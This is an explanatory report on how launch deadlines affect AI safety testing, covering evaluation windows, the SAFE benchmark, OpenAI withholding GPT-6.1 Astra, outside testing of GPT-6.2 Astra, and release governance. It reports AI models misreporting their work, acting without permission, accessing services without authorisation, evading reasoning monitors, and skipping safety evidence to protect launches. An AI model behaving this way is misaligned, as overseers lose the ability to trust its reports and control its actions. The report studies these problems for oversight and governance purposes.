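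In its account, OpenAI mentions no deadline, event or competitor. The case therefore shows that a company can dismiss testers' doubts without any known pressure from a date. The testers with doubts had to prove them, much as Boisjoly had to at Thiokol, but they had only an impression to set against favourable numbers. OpenAI said it would consider blocking future launches over such model behaviour, even when the evidence was not numerical.

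OpenAI reportedly moved up the release of GPT-5.2 to answer a rival. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong reviews, and Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in early December. The Verge reported that OpenAI had brought GPT-5.2 forward from later that month, and it came out on December 11. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said that the work had taken many months and that the code red was not the reason for releasing it that week.

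The timing suggests competition, but the Journal reported that the employees it described wanted a better product, not that they were worried about danger. A company can hurry a release by dropping features or polish without changing its safety tests.

### Whether evaluation windows have shrunk

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, and pointed to its automated tools and tests of near-final models.

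The best outside figures come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own. It has often reported how long before a release it received a model.

| Model and release date | Who tested it | Evaluation window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and outside testers | 6 months | City AM |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week | Sun Journal |
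| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's safety teams | 9 days | Kahn and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week, with an earlier version | METR |
| New models, spring 2025 | Safety evaluators | Days, sometimes less than a week | City AM |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | About 4 weeks | METR |

The apparent drop in testing time after GPT-4 is based on figures that measure different things. The six months before GPT-4's release, which OpenAI described as time spent making the model safer, included building safeguards as well as testing. The week for GPT-4o covered only one team's tests near the end. According to OpenAI, outside testers had been trying successive versions of GPT-4o since early March 2024, more than two months before the launch.

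METR got more time to test models as 2025 went on, but it said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools, so it might have underestimated the model. Testers can get very different amounts of time with the same model, so METR's three weeks don't contradict reports that others had less than a week.

Automation could make up for some of the lost time. If testers find flaws at a constant rate, as in the formula used earlier for HealthCare.gov and TSB, they would have to work about 26 times as fast to find in a week what they used to find in six months (180 ÷ 7 ≈ 26). That speedup is realistic for tests that already exist, because a company can run thousands of prompts at once on more computers.

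Finding a danger that nobody has thought of is hard to speed up. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into their work. Some tests also have a minimum length. Researchers testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work must wait for the novices to do the work, and a task that takes an AI agent ten hours still takes ten hours when a thousand copies attempt it at once. Long tests become more important as agents take on longer jobs.

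Continuous testing is a better answer to the criticism. Testers who have followed a model through months of development may need only a few days to check the last version. This works if the last changes are small and the testers have time to confirm that they are. The weakness is that a lab can rely on earlier results without repeating all the tests on the version it releases, as OpenAI did with o1.

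The headlines went further than the evidence, which shows only that OpenAI sometimes gave testers very little time with important models in 2024 and 2025, and that some testers thought it was too little. The testing windows did not shrink steadily, and the figures cover only one company and end with GPT-5 in August 2025. They also don't show how many dangers the testers missed. To find out, someone would have to keep testing the same version after its release and count the dangers a longer window would have caught.

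### AI agents that decide on releases

If AI agents run more of the tests, companies may also let them decide whether a product is ready. An agent that would respond well to a worrying report might never open it. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) presents a benchmark called SAFE to measure how often this happens.

In each scenario, a model is responsible for deploying a system in healthcare, fraud detection, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. It can inspect the safety evidence first or deploy immediately. If it inspects the evidence, it learns what the problem is and can then halt the deployment, proceed or fix part of the problem. A successful deployment earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

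Tafveez varied the chance that an inspection would reveal an issue (10%, 40% or 70%) and how serious the issue would be, from a documentation error to bias against a protected group. Inspecting was free, used up 10, 30 or 60 points, or could trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project. The evidence was a report offered to the model, a report the model had to look for, or a set of loosely relevant records. This made 900 scenarios, and Tafveez ran each one five times on each of four models.

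The payoffs favour deployment. If p is the chance that the launch fails, then:

average score for deploying unchecked = 100 × (1 − p) − 150 × p = 100 − 250p

This is above zero whenever p is less than 40%. An agent that cares only about its score would therefore rather deploy unchecked than halt, even with a one-in-three chance of failure. It can often do better by inspecting first. Suppose an inspection always reveals a fault that would make the launch fail, and the agent then halts. Its average score is 100 × (1 − p) minus the cost of inspecting, so:

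gain from inspecting = 150p − cost of inspecting

Inspecting is then worth up to 15 points when the chance of failure is 10%, 60 points when it is 40%, and 105 points when it is 70%. But SAFE gives the chance that an inspection reveals an issue, which may be too trivial to make the launch fail. The scenarios therefore have no exact right answer, and skipping an inspection isn't necessarily reckless.

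The table shows how often the models inspected when a report was on offer:

| | o3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 48% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Negligible issue | 15% | 39% | 51% | 85% |
| Serious issue | 89% | Nearly 100% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% chance of an issue | 40% | 60% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| 70% chance of an issue | 53% | 74% | 81% | Nearly 100% |

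The models' choices depended much more on how bad an issue would be than on how likely it was. Tafveez finds this surprising because nearly all of the models explained their choices by weighing expected gains and losses, but the gap may be less odd than it looks. If an agent followed the formula above and assumed that only the two more serious kinds of issue would make a launch fail, it would inspect in half of those cases when the chance of an issue was 10% and in all of them when it was 70%. Its overall inspection rate would rise by about 25 percentage points, compared with 13 to 21 points for the three models with room to change.

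More worryingly, the models' explanations often didn't match what changed their decisions. When Tafveez took cases that Sonnet 4.6 had skipped and raised the chance of an issue to 70%, the model mentioned the change in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez also replaced the loose records with a report that the model could look for. This changed about half to four-fifths of the selected decisions, depending on the model, but the models mentioned it in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. A manager who read an agent's reasons for skipping a check could easily misjudge what led to the decision.

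Another experiment comes closest to testing launch pressure. In 50 scenarios where no points were deducted for inspecting the evidence, o3, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected it. When they learned that any problem they found would have to be fixed and might delay or cancel the launch, o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. When problems still had to be fixed but could not cancel the launch, the rates rose to 86% and 96%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always inspected in both cases. So o3 seems to have been avoiding the loss of the launch more than the work of fixing the problem. Deducting 60 points for the evidence had a larger effect, reducing inspections to 18% for o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for Opus 4.8.

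Yet the mandatory review in the main benchmark did not deter the models from inspecting, even though it could also cancel the project. Three of them inspected nearly every time, and o3 inspected more often than when the evidence only lowered its score. Tafveez suggests that mentioning formal duties may make an inspection look like a routine step. The ethics staff at technology companies similarly said that a required assessment spared them from having to volunteer an objection.

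Once the models had seen a serious problem, they halted in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. With minor problems they often chose a partial fix, but three of the four models mostly described it too vaguely for anyone to check later. Another AI model labeled these explanations, and its labels matched those of two human readers in 68% and 81% of cases, so the exact shares are uncertain.

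SAFE is a simplified test, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Each model answers a single prompt that lists the choices and most of the relevant numbers, whereas an agent running a real release would have to notice that evidence was missing. The scenarios also include no public launch date or competitor. Researchers could add a public launch date by giving the same agents identical evidence with the launch either a day or a month away, then telling some of them that the company had already announced the date.

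## Who can stop an AI release, and when someone did

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had reportedly planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". By contrast, OpenAI launched GPT-4o on its planned date in 2024 despite complaints about hurried testing.

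### GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, was the first report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and could finish more hard tasks without human help. But Jain told Zeff that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

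The researchers who ran OpenAI's internal tests raised the concern about GPT-6.1, but it is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it to the press, but the company's leaders make such decisions under its Preparedness Framework. The framework may not have been the reason, since its thresholds cover dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and these faults were in the model's behaviour. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI said it would consider blocking launches over behaviour, and the GPT-6.1 decision looks like an example.

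News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or scrapped it. Zeff wrote "scrapping", while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* used a phrase that could mean either. "Scrapped" fits better, because Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, and the next Astra it released was GPT-6.2. (OpenAI did publish safety results for another 6.1 model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).)

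Nothing shows that OpenAI planned to present the model at its annual developer conference, which opened the next day, though the timing makes the story sound like a last-minute cancellation. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a new Astra would be among the announcements. OpenAI may not have chosen when the news came out, since Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision only after the Journal's report.

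The press reports don't mention a public promise of an October release, so the case is better evidence that a company will give up an internal target than that it will break a public commitment.

OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers lost only an improvement to a product that was less than a month old. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

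The standard was also fairly high, because Jain compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than models OpenAI was selling in the summer. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because the reports give no scores. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, agreed with the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

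### Other reasons to hold it back

That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and the week before the announcement it paused training of its most advanced models, the Associated Press reported. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to act without permission was the same kind of fault. If OpenAI had released the model and a similar incident had followed, the company could hardly have claimed that it was unforeseen.

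Political pressure was growing too. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for the industry to slow down. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, would make companies keep the ability to shut down their models, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu of California. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That could have been a reason to release or to hold back, since investors like new products and dislike scandals.

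The safety concern may still have been sincere, since honest managers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results in different circumstances. The incidents and the politics had made a failure more damaging to OpenAI, while GPT-6 Astra had made waiting less damaging. For example, suppose that waiting removes a 2% risk of an incident that would do OpenAI 500 units of damage, which makes waiting worth 10 units. OpenAI should wait if the delay does 5 units of damage because it already has a strong model on sale, but not if the delay does 20 because a rival is ahead.

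Judging how firm OpenAI's bar is would require seeing it fail a model when delay would hurt the company. Its other public delays offer only partial evidence. In July 2025 it postponed a model that users could download and run themselves, and Altman explained that the company could not take such a model back once it was out, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model the next month.

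In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic insisted at the time that its safeguards were good enough to carry on, so OpenAI risked falling behind. The model came out about four weeks later.

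### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it had confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1. One of the outside testers published its dates. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model could help someone misuse biology:

| Date | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
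| October 30 | It sends OpenAI its first findings | 18 |
| November 6 | It receives updated launch candidates | 11 |
| November 13 | It delivers its final report | 4 |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

In one test, an AI agent has to get around the checks that companies run before they make DNA to order. SecureBio first tested a version of OpenAI's model with the separate screening software switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. It refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public would have had some protection anyway, but people can sometimes trick or bypass screening software.

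SecureBio had no power to stop the release, but it reported the fault 18 days before, so OpenAI had time to fix it and SecureBio had time to check the fix. If SecureBio had reported it on November 16, OpenAI would have had to choose between keeping the release date and fixing the fault.

The results on honesty were less reassuring. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long review of OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thought the similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, because tests become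 more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not always honest about what it had done. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2, which had a related fault. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted it because the new model no longer overstepped its permissions. The company may also have lowered its standard for release. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests as GPT-6.2 would show which explanation is right.

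### Who can stop a release at three AI companies

The three companies' published rules give the power to stop a release to different people:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a release | Company leaders, or a committee of the board | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal review councils |
| Who may overrule them | Leaders may reject their advisers' recommendations, but have no stated power to overrule the committee | Nobody named, though the board oversees both | Not stated |
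| Whether a rival's release can loosen the rules | Yes, under set conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Known use | Several delays | One model kept from general release | None known |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay a release, is the strongest of these bodies on paper. Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that it became independent in 2024, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as its chair. Altman left the committee at that point, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

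Since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit that oversees the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, notes that directors of the company must consider only the company's mission, not its profits, in safety decisions. The group also cites Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had used its authority to delay releases, and calls this "limited evidence" that the nonprofit is doing its job.

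At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to tell the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members, who own no shares in Anthropic, can elect a majority of its directors but cannot directly veto a release.

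That policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival released something equally dangerous without them. The third version, from February 2026, went further and dropped Anthropic's earlier promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe in time. Anthropic argued that one company's pause would do little good if less careful developers carried on. This argument about total risk is reasonable, but every company in a race can make it at the same time.

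In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations to help them fix their systems. Anthropic said its policy had not required this. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, company leaders seem to have stopped the release through their ordinary authority rather than a formal approval process. It is good that they were willing to do this, but future leaders would be just as free to release such a model.

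Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the vaguest about who can stop a release. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go on general release only after an "appropriate" governance body accepts the written case that it is safe. Google also made its adoption of these measures depend partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones. There seems to be no public case of Google's councils refusing a release, which could mean they approve everything or settle problems before anyone outside hears of them.

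### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA has tried a more independent arrangement for about 20 years. After the loss of Columbia, the investigation board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on all waivers to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up three lines of authority, for engineering, safety and astronauts' health. A programme manager who wants to accept a risk to a crew needs the agreement of the relevant authorities and the consent of the astronauts.

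In NASA's formal dissent process, the person who objects and the manager write down the facts they agree on, then each states a position, and managers one level up decide. This addresses what went wrong before the Challenger launch, when the most senior managers never heard that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

Officials who object to a launch don't always stop it. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off part of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, then the NASA Administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights, since NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010. Discovery flew safely in July. One safe flight doesn't show that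 Griffin was right, but he knew about the objections, gave his reasons in public and took responsibility before the launch.

NASA faced a harder decision with Boeing's Starliner capsule. In June 2024 it carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station for a planned visit of about a week, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Boeing was confident the capsule could bring them home, but NASA sent it back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA chose the safer option even though it was slow, costly and embarrassing for Boeing.

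NASA's own inquiry, published in February 2026, nonetheless strongly criticised how the agency had made its decisions. It found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced how managers judged risk. Arguments about how to bring the crew home had become unprofessional, and some interviewees felt that managers dismissed anyone who disagreed with the outcome the managers wanted. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, considered the leadership failures more troubling than the faulty thrusters.

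Starliner was already in orbit, so the pressure came from a programme's goal rather than a launch date. Staff had a formal right to dissent, but using it was still unpleasant. Staff at an AI company that copied NASA's rules might find the same, particularly if objecting to a release meant opposing the chief executive.

### What state laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, makes a company's own rules harder to ignore but does not let any official stop a release. Companies that develop the largest models and have revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including how they decide whether to release a model, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code for AI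 developers.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including when the company breaks its own published framework. An unsigned override, which might once have been a private matter, can therefore be illegal. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue for the companies covered, so the fine would not deter them much. A company may also rewrite its framework, but it must publish the change and the reasons within 30 days, so there would still be a public record of any change made shortly before a launch.

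SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious risks. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must let them report such concerns internally and anonymously, and keep them informed of what happens. These rules make speaking up less risky for people like the man who left his company's AI ethics work because he expected to become an unprotected whistle-blower.

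But the protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester who thought GPT-6.1 Astra was too dishonest to release might struggle to show that releasing it risked harm on that scale.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to California's law, but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have put a legal limit on the release decision itself, though courts would have had to settle much of what "unreasonable" meant. The ban was dropped when Governor Kathy Hochul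 negotiated changes before signing the bill.

### Whether a company's own committee will say no

Critics of these arrangements argue that people who depend on a company will seldom stop it from releasing a product. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford quoted by the Science Media Centre, welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but did not want such choices to rest only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for governments to set enforceable limits.

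OpenAI's committee depends on the company for information as well. OpenAI's employees run most of the safety tests and company leaders brief the committee on them, so its members can't object to a danger that nobody has looked for. The company can also reorganise the employees who run the tests. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in August 2026 the company dissolved the Preparedness team, which had tested GPT-4o in a week, and moved its work into other groups.

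Defenders can reply that, six weeks after that reorganisation, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers objected. They can add that a small number of refusals is weak evidence that a committee lacks independence. A perfectly independent committee that refuses one release in 20 on average would still have about a 36% chance of approving 20 releases in a row (0.95^20). A good committee may also refuse less often over time, because engineers fix problems before the review.

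Reviewers outside the company would still face some pressure. The FDA does not sell drugs, but it approves more of them in December, and those drugs have more reported side effects. Outsiders also tend to know less about a model than the people who built it. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that having outsiders do some of the testing, and publish what they found and when they found it, would be a partial remedy.

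The critics have the better argument about what the public can check. Kolter disclosed the committee's delays while testifying in a lawsuit. If OpenAI regularly published how often the committee delayed releases, for how long, and what changed as a result, outsiders could begin to judge whether the committee is a real obstacle to a launch.

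## Ways to keep the date from deciding the outcome

People with the power to stop a launch are more likely to use it if stopping would cause little disruption and they already have the test results. An organisation can arrange both by changing how it schedules the work. No trials seem to have compared projects that made these scheduling changes with similar projects that did not, so the evidence for them comes mostly from past failures and the drug-approval data.

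### Announcing the date after the gate

The simplest remedy for the pressure of publicity is to announce the launch date only after the go/no-go decision, so that postponing before then breaks no promise. The White House had publicly committed to HealthCare.gov's launch date, so the main contractor did not ask for more time. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra before it had promised the public a date, as far as press reports show. These cases are consistent with public promises making delay harder, but the two projects differed in so many other ways that the comparison proves little.

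Announcing a date late does not remove the deadline. FDA staff approve more drugs in December even though nobody has promised approval by then, and a company can keep an internal date that every employee treats as fixed. Some launches also need a public date so that customers can prepare. NASA named a date and a backup for the Demo-2 flight while a further review was still to come. People will take seriously that a date depends on a review only if the organisation has moved dates before.

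A company can easily wait until after the release decision to send party invitations. The benefit is probably small, since the evidence that a festive mood changes safety decisions is weak, but testers would at least not see the invitations as a sign of which decision their leaders expect. The company could also hold the party when testing ends, whatever the result, to thank everyone involved, including those who found a reason to wait.

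### Counting the window from the final version

A late build shortens testing only if the launch date is fixed. A company can instead fix the length of the evaluation period and start it when testers receive the version that will ship. If that version arrives 23 days late, the launch moves back 23 days, and testers do not have to rush to make up for a delay they did not cause.

Builders can get around the rule by handing over an unfinished version to start the testing window and then continuing to change it. Testers should therefore test again if the version changes. Restarting the whole window after every small fix would be slow and would discourage builders from fixing faults found late. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a short set of tests after any change and the full set after a large one. The testers should decide which changes are large, because the launch date gives builders a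 reason to call a change small.

The invented project from the discussion of HealthCare.gov illustrates these rules. It had 100 working days, planned to test for the last 30, and finished building on day 93. Suppose also that if the version has not launched by day 113, the builders replace it that day with a new one that introduces a serious flaw.

| Rule | New version launches | Days spent testing it | Chance of finding a serious flaw |
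|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed launch date | Day 100 | 7 | 30% |
| 30-day window from the final version, no late change | Day 123 | 30 | 78% |
| Same window, version changed on day 113, no restart | Day 123 | 10 | 39% |
| Same change, but the window restarts | Day 143 | 30 | 78% |
| Fallback version launches on day 100, new version follows, no late change | Day 123 | 30 | 78% |

If the 30-day test period doesn't restart after the change, testers have only ten days to find the flaw it introduced, even though the project appears to have had the full 30. Restarting gives them 30 days but makes the launch 43 days late. The fallback version, an earlier one that has already passed its tests, is the only option in the table that keeps both the public date and the full test period.

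### The European Union's 20 days

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies a length for the evaluation window. The code explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following the code comply with the law.

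Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. They note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In the invented project, five days of testing would find the flaw 22% of the time, and 20 days would find it 63% of the time.

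Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can try basic prompts and existing benchmarks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. As a result, they mainly find obvious weaknesses. More time can also show that a worrying result was a false alarm, as OpenAI says happened with GPT-4o's persuasion score. The argument is sensible and based on how testers work, but an experiment would be stronger evidence. It could, for example, give similar teams one week or four with the same model and compare what they find.

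The code has two exemptions that a company might use to save time before a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that signatories need not bring in outside evaluators if the model is comparably safe to one they have already assessed, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that starts looking three weeks before its launch may well find no evaluators available, and might then try to claim the second exemption.

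The exemption for comparable models is harder to abuse. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* allows it only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model's scores on simple benchmarks must also be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, and it must leave a safety margin for what it doesn't know. A model launched because it is much more capable should seldom qualify, although the company makes that assessment itself.

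A 20-day window protects the public only if testers spend it on something close to the released version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during that time. SecureBio had 16 weekdays between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release, but only seven from the day it received updated launch candidates. Some of the changes were useful because they fixed a fault that SecureBio had found. But under a rule that counts from first access, the developer would get credit for more than twice as much testing time as the later versions received.

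### Writing the stopping conditions in advance

If managers write down beforehand which results would stop a launch, they can't quietly raise the standard of proof after seeing a worrying result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires signatories to define in their safety frameworks the criteria they will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Setting criteria in advance helps keep the burden of proof from shifting, whether the pressure comes from a promise, a competitor or a tired team.

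No launch rule for Challenger covered the temperature of the boosters' seals, so Thiokol's engineers had to propose one the evening before the launch.

TSB set written principles to protect its testing but departed from three of them to stay on schedule for April, so it matters who can change the conditions for a release. One safeguard is to apply any change only from the next release onwards. Another is to specify what happens when a test result is missing. HealthCare.gov never had a complete end-to-end test. If a missing result had counted as a failure, the site could not have opened unless someone signed an override.

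Managers can still choose launch conditions that any product would meet, or word them so vaguely that nothing counts as a breach. Even conditions set in good faith will miss some problems. When OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, the company had no test for flattery, so no condition could have covered flattery. Someone therefore needs the authority to stop a launch for a reason the conditions don't include.

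### Keeping something else to launch

Having a fallback version ready makes it easier to hold back a new one on launch day. OpenAI kept an earlier version of GPT-4o ready for this reason. The event can go ahead with the fallback, and the new version can follow once it passes its safety checks. Preparing other announcements, such as a new tool or a lower price, can help in a similar way, because the organisation can then drop one item without cancelling the event.

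Having the old version ready to present instead eases the pressure from both the deadline and the publicity, but it has limits. Engineers must have checked that the old version still works with the current systems, and someone must have prepared a presentation about it, or managers will have no real alternative on the day. A fallback also does little about competition, because last month's model may not compete with a rival's new one. When a safety result is ambiguous, managers will still prefer to show the better product.

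### Releasing in stages

Software companies often combine a staged rollout with feature switches. They install the new code with the feature turned off, then turn it on for chosen users without installing anything else. If something goes wrong, they turn it off again.

A feature switch lets a company install software weeks early, try it on a few real users, and hold the public event after the software has worked for a while. Launch day then becomes one of the least risky days. TSB did close to the opposite by moving nearly all its customers at once, so its platform first ran under full load in public view.

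Whether a small first stage reveals a problem depends on how common the problem is. If each user has a chance p of suffering harm, then among n users:

chance of at least one case = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a product has 100 million users and the first stage includes 1% of them, or one million. A fault that harms one user in 100,000 will harm about ten people in that stage, which is enough for an attentive company to notice. Stopping the release there spares about 990 others. A fault that harms one user in ten million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage. If it doesn't appear, it will harm about ten people as the release reaches everyone else.

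The calculation also assumes that harm appears quickly and that someone connects it with the product. The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern alleged harm from conversations that went on for months, far longer than a two-week first stage. Staging is even less effective against deliberate misuse, since one criminal among the first million users may be enough to cause harm. It doesn't work at all for a model that people can download and keep.

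Companies can also misuse staged releases. Managers may skip tests on the grounds that the first users will find the faults, which makes those users testers without their consent. Or they may schedule the stages by date, with 10% of users on Tuesday and everyone on Friday, so that a date can decide the outcome at every stage. To prevent this, each stage needs its own condition for moving to the next.

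### Reviewing hurried approvals again

To address the December rush in drug approvals, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some of the drugs approved in busy periods would get another review before the final go-ahead. They also suggest requiring agencies to spread approvals more evenly over time.

A company could require a second review of any launch approved in the last few days before a public date, or after a shortened evaluation window. Reviewers who took no part in the original decision would examine the same evidence while the product stayed unreleased or limited to a small share of users. This would address hurried reading of results, which longer testing does not, but it would not make up for evidence that nobody had collected.

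The proposal is untried, and it could backfire if the original reviewers relax because someone else will check their work. Managers might also date an approval one day before the busy period begins to avoid a second review. Reviewing a random sample of the unhurried approvals too would help with both problems, because nobody could be sure of escaping a review. Over the years, the company would also learn whether reviewers reverse hurried approvals more often than others, a comparison that accident inquiries can't provide.

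Spreading out approvals would suit a company with few safety testers and several launches in the same month, but some finished, safe products would have to wait for a free slot.

### Credit for stopping a launch

These rules depend on people willing to use them, and technology companies have tended to promote employees for shipping products. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU code asks companies to discourage excessive risk-taking by creating incentives and giving staff enough independence.

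It is better to judge a launch decision by what the person knew at the time than to reward every stopped launch, which would encourage too many stops. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that this is hard, because people rated a manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as one who succeeded. It may help to have assessors read the evidence without knowing the outcome, so that they can give equal credit for a well-supported "go" and a well-supported "hold".

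Such assessments need good records. The code requires signatories to keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If those records include when managers set the launch date and when testers received each version, an assessor could see whether anyone objected in time and what happened next.

### Anthropic's waiting periods

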